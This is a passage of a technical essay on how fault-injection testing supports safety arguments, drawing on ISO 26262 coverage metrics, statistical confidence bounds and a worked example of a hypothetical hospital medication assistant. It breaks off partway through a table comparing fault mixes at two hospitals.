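# What fault-injection results can establish in safety arguments for AI systems

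## Faults, safety mechanisms and safety arguments

The British standards body BSI (2023), in its vocabulary for automated driving, defines fault injection as the deliberate insertion of "faults, errors or failures" into a system to observe how it responds. Engineers use it mostly to test the parts that handle faults, such as memory checks, backup computers, alarms and automatic shutdowns. Those parts do little in normal operation, so months of trouble-free running are weak evidence that they work.

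In the car industry, fault-injection tests have an established place in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the volume that defines the standard's terms, describes the series as an adaptation for road vehicles of IEC 61508, an older standard for safety-related electronics in general. AI developers also use fault injection. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 160 papers and code repositories on failures in AI systems and how testers simulate them. Some fault-injection results are used in a safety case, the document in which a developer argues that a product is safe enough to use. How strongly they support that argument depends on a few distinctions that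 car engineers take for granted.

### From fault to failure

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system. If a cosmic ray upsets a memory cell in a car's computer, the upset is the fault and the wrong stored value is the error. If a program then reads that value and makes the car brake for no reason, the braking is the failure.

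The chain often stops before a failure occurs. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until something activates it, and note that many errors never reach the system's output, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value before using it. The chain also repeats from one component to the next, because a failed component's wrong output is a fault for the component that receives it.

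Some writers put the error before the fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software vocabulary in which an error, often a human mistake, manifests in the software as a fault. Anyone comparing two safety documents should check which usage each one follows.

A safety mechanism is a part of the system that detects or controls faults so that they do not cause harm. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary of ISO 26262 terms, lists error-correcting codes among the mechanisms that store extra information next to the data and check that the two agree. A small textbook example, the seven-bit Hamming code, has check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 and data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The circuit sets each check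 bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. If bit 6 flips, the groups for checks 2 and 4 contain an odd number of 1s, while the group for check 1 stays even. Adding the numbers of the two failed checks, 2 + 4, gives the position of the bad bit, 6, and the circuit flips it back.

An engineer can test this by flipping bits deliberately instead of waiting for cosmic rays to flip them. She stores a word, flips one bit in a simulation or through a debugging port, reads the word back and records whether the value is correct. If she repeats this for each of the seven positions, the circuit corrects all seven errors.

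Then she flips two bits at once, say 3 and 5. Checks 2 and 4 come out odd again, so the circuit "repairs" bit 6, which was fine, and the word now has three wrong bits. All 21 possible pairs leave wrong data in this way. The same circuit therefore scores 7 out of 7 or 0 out of 21, depending on what the engineer chose to flip. (Real memories usually add one more check bit, which lets the circuit detect a double flip, though not repair it.)

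The fault model is her choice of what to alter, where and when. The fault space is everything that could go wrong, and a fault list names only some of it. A residual fault is a dangerous fault that gets past the mechanism meant to cover it, as the double flip does here. A latent fault goes unnoticed and does harm only in combination with a second fault. For example, a broken correction circuit has no visible effect until a bit flips.

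### A medication assistant

A hospital medication assistant can serve as an example; the system and all numbers given for it are invented. A nurse selects a patient and a drug. A search component, the retriever, fetches the drug's information sheet from the hospital's document store. A language model takes in the sheet and the patient's record, requests recent kidney results from a laboratory service if the dose depends on them, and drafts a dose. A checker, written in ordinary code with no machine learning, compares the draft with a table of each drug's lowest and highest permitted doses and raises a warning if the draft falls outside that range. A display shows the nurse the dose and any warning.

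The hazard, meaning the potential source of harm, is a wrong dose shown without a warning. The checker is the main safety mechanism against it. The developer's fault list has four classes.

| Fault class | What the tester alters | How a wrong dose could follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong document | The sheet that the retriever hands to the model | The model works from instructions for another drug, or another form of the same drug |
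| Stale patient record | The record that reaches the model | The model applies the right rule to last year's weight |
| Tool timeout | The laboratory service, which gives no answer in time | The model drafts a dose without the kidney result |
| Corrupted output | The drafted dose, after the model has produced it | 2.5 mg turns into 25 mg |

The tester injects a wrong document by intercepting the retriever's output. When the nurse asks about tablets, the tester replaces the retrieved sheet with the one for the injectable form of the same drug. The swapped sheet is the fault, and a wrong draft dose inside the system is the error. If that dose is outside the range in the table, the checker warns and the error goes no further. If it is inside the range, the nurse sees the wrong dose without a warning, and the hazard has occurred.

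The substitution imitates the retrieval of a wrong sheet without reproducing any particular cause, which could be a mislabelled file, an out-of-date search index or two drugs with similar names. This approach is legitimate and takes little effort, and BSI's definition allows for it by including errors and failures among the things a tester may insert. However, the test does not show which of those causes exist in the product or how often they occur.

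A fault's position also affects whether a checker can catch it. The checker can catch a decimal point lost between the model and the checker, but not one lost between the checker and the display. A report that lists only "corrupted output" leaves out where the fault occurred, which is what a reader most needs to know.

An injection campaign is a full set of such injections, with a stated fault list and scoring rule. It also needs a workload, which is the set of patients and drug requests that the assistant handles during the test, and an oracle, which is the means of judging whether a response was acceptable. The oracle is trivial for the memory word, because the engineer knows what she stored, but judging a drafted dose may take a pharmacist.

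### Random and systematic failures

ISO 26262 deals with two sources of risk, random hardware failures and systematic failures, and fault injection suits the first much better. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time but follows a probability distribution. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary in the manual of a safety-analysis tool, adds that engineers can predict the rates of such failures "with reasonable accuracy". The usual unit is FIT (failures in time), the number of failures expected in one billion hours of operation. If a million cars each contain one part rated at 100 FIT and run 400 hours a year, about 40 of those parts will fail every year, though nobody can predict which ones.

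A systematic failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever its conditions recur. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduces the IEC 61508 definition, which adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate the failure. Replacing the part with a new copy therefore does not eliminate it.

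Duplicating a chip protects against random faults better than against systematic ones. Two independent chips seldom fail at the same time, since the chance of both failing is the product of the two separate chances. Bell, a specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, explains that this calculation doesn't hold for systematic faults, because a mistake in the specification makes both copies fail together. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints an analysis, first published in 1995, of industrial incidents involving control systems. According to the trade report *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, the analysis covered 34 incidents and attributed 44% of them mainly to inadequate specification and another 20% to changes made after the system had gone into service. The sample is small and old, and HSE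 selected the cases for their lessons, so the percentages are a poor guide to frequencies today, but they do show that much can go wrong in a control system without any component wearing out.

Software does not wear out, and functional safety standards treat every software fault as systematic. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that these standards set numerical failure targets only for random hardware faults. Khlaaf goes further and argues that techniques built on random failure do not suit AI systems, because they will not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures.

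It is tempting to conclude that probability has no place in the analysis of software. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* takes up this inference and rejects it. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on that input, but the inputs may arrive at random, and then so do the failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the same idea as a formula for a trained model that no longer changes:

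P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term wrong(x) is 1 if the model answers x incorrectly and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is how often x occurs. All the randomness comes from P(x), which depends on where the model is used and not on the model itself.

Suppose the assistant's retriever always fetches the wrong sheet for exactly one drug. If one request in 2,000 at a general hospital concerns that drug, the retriever fails there with probability 0.0005. At a specialist clinic where one request in 50 concerns it, the same software fails with probability 0.02, forty times higher. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, and ISO defines a part's base failure rate for "a given application use case", but a chip buyer can usually look up a starting figure. Nobody publishes one for a retriever that confuses two drug names, and the figure would change with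 the next software update or the next drug added to the store. Khlaaf's objection and Pai's formula are therefore compatible. A developer can estimate a failure probability for a stated operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input and condition occurs in real use, but cannot tell from that estimate which drug name causes the failures.

Language models complicate this a little, since many of them choose their words partly by chance and can give different answers to the same question, whereas Pai assumes a model that always gives the same response to the same input. Their mistakes are still systematic failures rather than random hardware failures, because the cause lies in the training data, the instructions or the design, and replacing the server will not remove it. Conventional software has a milder form of the problem, in that a systematic failure can look random to the person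 investigating it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large programs are "elusive", with triggers so intricate that engineers struggle to reproduce them.

The causes listed in the sources suggest that most faults in AI products are systematic, although no source here counts them. Yu and colleagues group the faults of AI services into bad or drifting data, coding mistakes, deployment mistakes such as an outdated model or a wrong file path, network trouble, and attacks. Only the network group could include many faults caused by worn-out equipment, although they also warn that graphics processor failures harm AI systems more than ordinary cloud services. Models also have a source of faults that conventional software lacks, because developers specify their behaviour largely through data. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a model will be wrong where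 its training data misses important cases.

Products with sensors have a more even mix of random and systematic failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults with a toolkit for injecting them, classifies a light detector's loss of sensitivity as a random failure and a firmware crash as a systematic one. It leaves effects such as scattering by airborne particles to ISO 21448, a companion standard for functions that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken. In a car, a perception model with a gap in its training data might well come under that standard. The distinction matters less for the medication assistant. The gap in its training data has a definite cause and produces the same kind of mistake whenever the conditions return, so the failure is systematic in the relevant sense.

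Of the assistant's four fault classes, only the timeout and the corrupted output could plausibly come from failing hardware, and even those more likely come from an overloaded service or a formatting bug.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Adler and Klaes divide it into top-level claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Each step of the argument derives a broader claim from narrower ones, and it holds only if certain assumptions hold. In their example, the claim that an infrared camera will detect workers near a machine rests on the assumption that body heat gets through whatever the workers are wearing.

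For the medication assistant, the top-level claim might be that nurses on the adult wards can use it safely. A narrower supporting claim is that the nurse sees a warning whenever a wrong document leads to a wrong dose. The developer offers evidence from an injection campaign in which testers swapped the document many times and recorded what the display showed. To accept the narrower claim on this evidence, a reader has to make four assumptions that the campaign does not test: that the swapped documents resemble the ones the retriever really confuses, that the requests resemble those on the wards, that the oracle recognised every wrong dose, and that the hospital runs the version the testers had.

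Avižienis and colleagues separate two ways in which protection against faults can fall short. The mechanism may fail on faults it was designed for, or the designers may have assumed the wrong faults. Injection measures the first directly, as the conditional probability that the mechanism works given that a fault of the listed kind has occurred. ISO 26262 uses a related quantity, diagnostic coverage, which is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. An injection campaign does not test the second unless somebody compares the fault list with the faults that occur in service. The memory circuit that scored seven out of seven had no defect, but its fault list covered only single flips and was therefore wrong for any memory in which two bits flip together.

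An injection result might serve as evidence for claims of different breadth. The narrowest is that the checker warned in a certain number of these injections. A broader claim is that it will warn about wrong documents in general. An even broader claim is that nurses will rarely see a wrong dose without a warning. Supporting that claim also requires knowing how often the retriever fetches the wrong document, and the testers have no data on this because they swapped every document themselves.

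## How ISO 26262 uses fault injection

Car engineers can get hardware failure rates from handbooks. They can combine these rates with a safety mechanism's diagnostic coverage to work out how many faults get past the mechanism. Fault injection helps to support the coverage figure. Engineers also use it to check that a mechanism meets its specification. *Using Fault Injection to Verify an AUTOSAR Application*, a paper about a car's headlight controller, mentions both uses. The two are easy to confuse, but a mechanism can pass every correctness test and still have low coverage.

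### Correctness and coverage

In an example with invented numbers, a pedal sensor's signal should lie between 0.5 and 4.5 volts, and a range check must put the motor into a safe mode within 50 milliseconds of any reading outside those limits. The tester forces the signal to 0 volts and then to 5 volts, at several speeds, and measures the delay. The check passes if the safe mode starts in time in every run. Even one late run is a defect that has to be fixed. The tester can judge the result without knowing how often pedal sensors fail.

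For coverage, somebody does. Part 5 of the standard deals with hardware, and there ISO (2018) lists typical ways for a sensor to fail: the reading goes out of range, shifts by an offset, sticks at a value within the range, or oscillates. The coverage of the whole sensor is an average over these failure modes:

K = Σ Dᵢ · Kᵢ

Dᵢ is the share of the sensor's failures that take form i, and Kᵢ is the share of those that the mechanism catches. Suppose 50% of failures go out of range, 30% stick within the range and 20% are offsets. The range check catches all of the out-of-range readings, none of the stuck ones, and the 10% of offsets large enough to cross a limit. Its coverage is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52, or 52%, so it misses 48% of failures even though it has no defect.

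Fault injection can provide the Kᵢ values but not the Dᵢ values. Sini, Violante and Tronci (2022), in *A Novel ISO 26262-Compliant Test Bench to Assess the Diagnostic Coverage*, describe a tool that measures the coverage of software checks on an emulated microcontroller. The tool forces bits of the program counter, the register that tracks which instruction comes next, to stay at 0 or 1. They warn that the results cannot be used directly in the standard's hardware metrics, because the probabilities of the underlying causes have to come from the chip maker's safety manual or the literature.

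A developer can also claim coverage without injecting faults. An annex to Part 5 lists common safety mechanisms and ranks their typical coverage as low, medium or high, which correspond to 60%, 90% and 99%. ISO treats these figures as a starting point and expects a rationale for the final claim, such as fault injection or an analytical argument. A figure of 99% in a safety case may therefore come from a fault-injection campaign, an analysis or largely from the annex, and the reader has to find out which.

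The typical figures also leave out timing. A fault that can occur at any moment counts as covered only if the mechanism detects it and reacts within the fault tolerant time interval, roughly the time the car can run with the fault before a hazard arises. A very thorough memory test that runs once an hour does little against a fault that causes harm within a second. Testers should therefore record both whether and when the alarm came.

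Coverage concerns random hardware failures, while a failed correctness test reveals a systematic fault, meaning a mistake in the mechanism's design or code. Using fault injection to test correctness therefore carries over to AI products fairly easily. If a tester swaps a document in the medication assistant and the checker misses an out-of-range dose, the checker has a defect, no matter how rarely the retriever fetches a wrong document.

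### Where the 2018 edition calls for it

The standard rates test methods for each ASIL, the integrity level of a safety goal, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). A safety goal is a top-level requirement, for example that the car must not brake without cause. In the table below, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. The ratings come from Parts 4, 5 and 6 of the standard (ISO, 2018). Part 4 covers the system and the whole vehicle, and Part 6 covers software.

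| Part | What the injection test should help to show | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Hardware and software together meet the technical safety requirements | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 4 | Mechanisms that detect hardware faults are effective | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 4 | The system meets its safety requirements | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 4 | Safety mechanisms in the system act correctly and in time | + | + | ++ | ++ |
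| 4 | The vehicle meets its functional safety requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 4 | Safety mechanisms in the vehicle act correctly and in time | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| 5 | The hardware meets its safety requirements | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 6 | A software unit meets its design and requirements | + | + | + | ++ |

The grades partly reflect the effort a test takes. At ASIL B, ISO highly recommends fault injection for checking the requirements of combined hardware and software but only recommends it for checking requirements on the full system. ISO attributes the difference to the effort of system-level tests.

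"Highly recommended" is also weaker than "required". For the hardware tests in Part 5, developers are supposed to use every recommended method on the list, but they may replace one if they justify the replacement. In Parts 4 and 6, fault injection is one of several alternatives, and developers choose a suitable combination and justify it. An ASIL D product could therefore comply with the standard without ever undergoing fault injection, so readers need the campaign report rather than the certificate to learn what the testers did.

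Testers alter different things at different levels. In a system test, they introduce faults while the product runs, through a special test interface or specially prepared hardware. In a software unit test, they may corrupt variables, change the code or overwrite processor registers. System tests suit only simple fault models, such as a component pin stuck at one value. For faults inside a chip, ISO refers engineers to clause 4.8 of Part 11, the semiconductor guidelines added to the series in 2018. The contents list for Part 11 (ISO, 2018) shows that this clause covers the variables of an injection and the use of its results in about two pages. A separate clause covers injection in simulations of digital chips.

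Ratings quoted from the 2011 edition may not match the table. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Reyes, 2012) summarised that edition as highly recommending fault injection for ASIL C and D at both system and software level. The system ratings match those in the 2018 edition, but the 2018 edition highly recommends fault injection for software units only at ASIL D. ISO may not have lowered the software rating, because Reyes may have been referring to software integration or tests of the complete embedded software, which Part 6 also covers. Citing the edition, part and test with each rating would avoid this ambiguity.

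### Sorting injected faults into classes

After an injection, the engineer assigns the fault to a class. Cha, Garg and colleagues list five classes in *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability and Automation For Validation And Metric Closure*. The memory with the Hamming code can illustrate them.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | The fault does not noticeably raise the chance of violating the safety goal | A flip in a cell that no program reads |
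| Single-point | The fault violates the goal by itself, and the element has no safety mechanism | A flip in a memory without check bits |
| Residual | The fault violates the goal by itself, because it gets past the element's safety mechanism | Two flips in one word |
| Multiple-point, detected | The fault does harm only together with another fault, and a mechanism detects it | One flip, which the circuit corrects |
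| Multiple-point, latent | The fault does harm only together with another fault, and nobody notices it | A broken correction circuit |

ISO 26262 classes even a single flipped bit as a "multiple-point" fault if it could do harm only when the correction circuit is also broken, because harm would then take two faults. It counts such a flip as detected, even if nothing alerts the driver, provided that the circuit also repairs the stored value. Faults that the driver perceives, for example through heavy steering, are grouped with detected ones.

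Cha and colleagues at Samsung and Siemens classify a dangerous fault as single-point without injecting it if no safety mechanism protects against it. A Siemens white paper describes identifying latent faults by injecting two faults, one to trigger the main safety mechanism and another into the mechanism itself. If no further mechanism covers the pair, the fault is latent. Engineers rarely inject more than two faults together, because ISO 26262 lets them treat a fault as safe if it can cause harm only in combination with at least two other independent faults, unless the safety concept depends on such combinations.

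A fault's class also depends on the safety goal. A fault that keeps a brake light off is safe with respect to preventing unwanted braking, but not to warning the driver behind. A run in which nothing happens does not prove that a fault is safe, because the workload may never have used the part that the tester broke.

### The formulas and their targets

Engineers add up the failure rates, written λ, of all the safety-related hardware, class by class. SPF stands for single-point faults, RF for residual faults, L for latent faults, D for detected or perceived multiple-point faults, and S for safe faults:

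λ = λ(SPF) + λ(RF) + λ(L) + λ(D) + λ(S)

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total that does not violate the safety goal by itself:

SPFM = 1 − Σ[λ(SPF) + λ(RF)] / Σλ

The latent-fault metric sets those single-point and residual faults aside and measures how much of the remainder is not latent:

LFM = 1 − Σλ(L) / Σ[λ − λ(SPF) − λ(RF)]

The standard also defines the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), which is the average probability per hour, over the product's operating life, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

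| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Hourly failure probability | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

ASIL A has no targets. All three targets are recommendations for ASIL B, but only the latent-fault target is a recommendation for ASIL C. ISO 26262 lets developers derive their targets from a similar, well-trusted design instead of using these figures.

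For example, suppose hardware has a total failure rate of 100 FIT, of which 40 FIT are safe and 60 FIT would violate the safety goal without a safety mechanism. A mechanism that covers 97% of the dangerous faults lets through 3% of 60 FIT, or 1.8 FIT. The single-point fault metric is then 1 − 1.8/100 = 98.2%, which meets the target for ASIL C but not for ASIL D. With 99% coverage, only 0.6 FIT get through and the metric rises to 99.4%, which meets the ASIL D target.

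The threshold for ASIL D is a coverage of about 98.3%, at which exactly 1 FIT remains uncovered. A campaign has to measure coverage quite precisely to show whether a mechanism meets that threshold, and sampling error can easily be larger than the difference between the mechanism's coverage and 98.3%.

The metric also depends on which failure rate the coverage applies to. In the example, it applies to the 60 dangerous FIT. ISO 26262 also gives a cautious shortcut that applies it to the whole failure rate, including safe faults. With that formula, 97% coverage leaves 3 FIT and gives a metric of exactly 97%, so the same mechanism only just meets the ASIL C target.

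Because the metric is a ratio, developers could improve it without making anything safer. If they added 100 FIT of harmless components to the example, the 1.8 FIT would stay the same but the total would rise to 200 FIT. The metric would then rise from 98.2% to 99.1%, which is enough for D. The standard requires a review that checks for this kind of padding. When one type of part fails far more often than the rest, its high score can also mask a low score elsewhere. If connectors account for 90% of the failure rate and score 99.9%, a processor that accounts for the other 10% can score 92% and the average is still 99.1%. ISO suggests separate targets for each kind of hardware to avoid this.

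The 97% mechanism, which catches 58.2 of the 60 dangerous FIT, can still leave latent faults. Suppose that 10 of those 58.2 FIT come from stuck memory bits that the circuit corrects at every read without reporting them. The memory keeps working, but one more flip in the same word would produce a wrong value. The latent-fault metric is then 1 − 10/98.2 = 89.8%, which meets the target for ASIL C but just misses the one for ASIL D. A tester who checks only whether the output data is correct would miss these faults.

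The hourly limit for ASIL D is 10⁻⁸, or 10 FIT. The 1.8 FIT in the example are well within it, although the single-point fault metric fails D. Less reliable hardware can pass the metric but exceed the hourly limit. At 5,000 FIT in total, a metric of 99.4% passes D, but the remaining 30 FIT are three times the limit. One reason for having ratios as well as an hourly limit is that failure rates are uncertain. If a handbook overstates every rate by a factor of three, the hourly figure is about three times too high, but the ratios stay the same.

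Pairs of faults also count towards the hourly figure, but they usually add little. If a mechanism breaks at a rate of 10 FIT and nobody notices during a life of 10,000 operating hours, the chance that it is broken at any given moment averages 0.005% over that time. Dangerous faults arriving at 58.2 FIT would then do harm through the broken mechanism at about 0.003 FIT, far below the 1.8 FIT that get past the working one.

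Developers may replace the hourly calculation with a part-by-part check, in which the required coverage rises with the part's failure rate. With the usual ASIL D limit, a part needs 90% coverage if its failure rate is up to 1 FIT, 99% if it is up to 10 FIT, and 99.9% if it is up to 100 FIT. If the 100 FIT in the example all belong to one part, 99% coverage easily meets the hourly limit but fails this check, even if the developer counts safe faults toward the coverage, as the standard permits. The developer would then have to improve the mechanism, justify the exception or use the hourly calculation.

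### What the targets assume

These metrics cover only random hardware failures. A design error that makes a chip fail in every car at the same temperature adds nothing to λ, so hardware that scores 99.4% may still contain such an error. Part 5 also excludes nominal performance, which is how well the electronics do their job when nothing is broken. The calculation therefore leaves out cases where a language model misreads an information sheet while running on a server that is working correctly.

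The targets are also relative to existing products. Clause 9.1 calls for evidence that the remaining risk is "sufficiently low", which ISO explains as comparable to the risks of "items already in use and known to be safe". According to a note in the same part, the hourly limits have no absolute significance and serve to compare a new design with older ones. If up to ten systems in a car could each violate the same ASIL D goal, each may have the full 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the total may reach 10⁻⁷. Comparing a new design with older ones is reasonable for power steering because engineers have decades of experience with earlier versions. The medication assistant has no such predecessors, so the 99% figure does not have the same backing.

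Failure rates are the other main assumption. ISO 26262 accepts rates from recognised handbooks, statistics on field returns, or expert judgement based on criteria the experts set in advance. If the evidence for a part's failure rate is insufficient, clause 8.4.4 requires the developer to find another remedy. If the only remedy is to add safety mechanisms, their coverage of residual faults must itself reach the target for the single-point fault metric, and their coverage of latent faults must reach the target for the latent-fault metric. The usual targets for an ASIL D safety goal are 99% and 90%, respectively.

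The arithmetic behind this rule is simple. Let the rest of the hardware have a failure rate Λ and a metric M, and let the new part have an unknown rate λ and a metric m. The combined metric is a weighted average:

(Λ · M + λ · m) / (Λ + λ)

If M and m are both at least 99%, the average is too, whatever the value of λ. High coverage of the new part therefore keeps an unknown failure rate from pulling the ratio below 99%.

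High coverage alone does not keep the hourly probability of failure within its limit. If the unknown rate turned out to be 100,000 FIT, 99% coverage would let through 1,000 FIT, a hundred times the ASIL D limit. Clause 8.4.4 is the part of Part 5 closest to the situation of most AI developers, who can measure how often a checker catches a fault but have no handbook for how often the fault occurs. However, it is not a precedent for accepting high coverage in place of a risk estimate, because it belongs to the rules for the ratio metrics, and the hourly calculation still needs a failure rate. Even the coverage figure depends on knowing what share of the part's failures comes from each failure mode.

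### A defect in a commercial timing monitor

The standard gives engineers little guidance on running fault-injection experiments. Piper, Winter and colleagues criticized the 2011 edition for this in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR*, as Reyes had before them. AUTOSAR is a software architecture that much of the car industry shares. For timing faults, Piper and colleagues found that the edition gave only a short list of effects, such as deadlocks and blocked execution. The list suggests what to inject, but not where or when. Part 11, added later, covers semiconductors, so it does not fill this gap in software testing.

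The experiment tested the timing monitor in a commercial AUTOSAR operating system. The monitor raises an error when a task, a program the system runs at regular intervals, exceeds its time budget. The test application was a simple cruise-control system with six tasks. It ran on a real processor board because simulators represent timing poorly.

In one experiment, the injected fault made the task that handles manual acceleration loop forever, starting 20 seconds into a 45-second run. When the operating system was configured to ignore the monitor's errors, the fault spread to a lower-priority task, and the car lost its manual braking and steering functions. With the monitor active, the braking and steering signals matched those of a fault-free run. The acceleration signal was still wrong because the operating system killed the looping task every time it started and had no replacement for it.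 The monitor contained the fault but did not restore manual acceleration, so whether it succeeded depends on the safety requirement.

The defect turned up in a second experiment. While reading the source code, Piper and colleagues had noticed that two monitors shared one hardware timer. One limits a task's total running time, and the other limits how long a task may lock a shared resource. The researchers injected an endless loop while a task held a resource, and set the lock budget sometimes shorter and sometimes longer than the running-time budget. Whichever budget ran out first should have determined the type of error, so they expected about half the errors to be of each type. The monitoring caught every fault at the right moment but reported all of them as lock errors. The vendor reproduced the problem, acknowledged it as a bug and fixed it.

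The wrong label matters because the car's software uses the error type to choose its reaction. If the testers had recorded only whether the monitor raised an alarm, they would have measured 100% coverage and missed the bug. They found it because they had predicted the correct response, including the error type, and compared the logs with that prediction.

The study used about 200 experiments, whereas large campaigns run hundreds of thousands. A small number is enough for finding a defect, because one reproducible example proves the defect exists, and the code review had already identified eleven places worth targeting. But 200 experiments would be weak evidence for a claim of 99% coverage.

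### The third edition

A third edition is due to replace the 2018 edition, but not soon. In March 2026 it was still a working draft, an early stage in ISO's process. ISO closed the comment period on a draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, on 3 March. It confirmed the 2018 text of Part 6 in November 2024 and is now revising it. The ratings and targets could therefore change. The draft's scope exempts systems already in production or development when the new edition appears, so safety cases that rely on the 2018 rules will probably remain in use for years afterwards.

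## Calculating a coverage figure and its margin of error

Measured coverage is a proportion. If testers inject n dangerous faults and the safety mechanism misses m of them, the estimate is

ĉ = (n − m) / n

Suppose testers cause 300 out-of-range doses in the medication assistant and the checker misses three. Measured coverage is 297/300, or 99.0%. Another 300 faults from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure, so an assessor wants to know how low the true coverage could plausibly be.

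### A lower bound

The textbook method starts from the standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value:

SE = √(ĉ(1 − ĉ) / n)

The standard error (SE) here is about 0.57 percentage points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lower bound at 95% confidence is ĉ − 1.645 · SE, or 98.1%, where ĉ is the estimated coverage.

The bell curve fits badly when misses are rare. After 100 injections without a miss, the standard error is zero and the formula gives a lower bound of 100%, even though 100 runs can't prove that the mechanism never misses. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) examines this weakness for systems with high coverage, which safety cases are usually about.

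For a single random sample, an exact bound is easy to compute. If the true coverage is c, the chance of at most m misses in n independent injections is

P = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − c)ⁱ · cⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to m

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The exact lower bound is the value of c at which this chance is 5%. With any lower coverage, so good a result would be even less likely. For three misses in 300, the bound is 97.4%, which is 0.7 points below the bell-curve answer. A developer who measured 99.0% has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, a coverage of about 97%.

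With no misses, the sum reduces to cⁿ. To show a coverage of c, the testers need cⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes at least ln 0.05 / ln c runs without a miss. Each miss they allow for raises the number of runs required.

| Coverage to show at 95% confidence | Injections with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

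Testers have to choose the number of runs beforehand. A team that plans 299 runs, sees a miss at run 250 and extends the test to 473 has given itself a second chance to pass, so its confidence is no longer 95%. A team that repairs the checker after a miss has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different checker. The formula also assumes independent runs and correct scoring, which are both harder to ensure when the inputs are open-ended.

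The closer the true coverage is to the target, the more injections it takes to tell them apart. *Whose fault is it?* (Efody) describes this as a trade-off for chip designers, who can either build a safety margin into the design or run a larger campaign afterwards. If the target is 99% and 0.5% of the injected faults get through, about 1,200 injections are enough to put the lower bound above the target. If 0.9% get through, about 27,000 are needed.

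Campaigns of that size are possible but slow. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993), Arlat, Costes and colleagues tested the network controllers of Delta-4, a European design for fault-tolerant computers, by forcing pins on 86 chips to 0 or 1. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, which took about 69 days of machine time. With the best hardware and software they tried, 18 of 4,019 faults got past the protections, a coverage of 99.55%. Their lower limit of 99.34% agrees with the exact formula.

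The 4,019 runs exclude those in which the injected fault never produced an error, because such runs didn't exercise the protections. The group identified these runs using current sensors on the injection probes. It observed each run for a limited time and counted any later response as a miss, which biases the coverage estimate downward.

Chip engineers often work in the other direction, from a desired margin of error to a sample size. Sharma, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Statistical Random Fault (SRF) Sampling for efficient Functional Safety*, take their formula from Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*:

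n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² · p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin, t is 1.645 for 90% confidence or 1.96 for 95%, and p is a guess at the proportion. The usual guess is 0.5, which is cautious because it gives the widest margin. The size of the fault list hardly affects the number of injections needed. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, a list of 636,046 faults requires about 9,460 injections, and a list of 40 million requires about 9,600.

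### Weighting by how often faults occur

A margin of error describes the mix of faults that the testers sampled, which may differ from the mix that occurs in use. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed validating fault-tolerant computers by injecting physical faults into a prototype. In the 1993 paper, the group defined coverage over pairs, each made up of a fault and whatever the system is doing when the fault strikes. Testers should draw both at random in the proportions they expect in operation. If they can't, they can correct the average afterwards with the occurrence rates of the different fault classes, just as ISO weights a sensor's failure modes:

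c = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the coverage of class i, and wᵢ is that class's share of the dangerous faults that really occur.

The weights can affect the coverage figure more than the injections do. In an example with invented numbers, testers inject 100 dangerous faults of each class into the medication assistant, and two hospitals have different mixes of faults.

| Fault class | Caught, out of 100 | Share of real faults, hospital A | Share of real faults, hospital B |
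| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong document | 90 | 20% | 10% |
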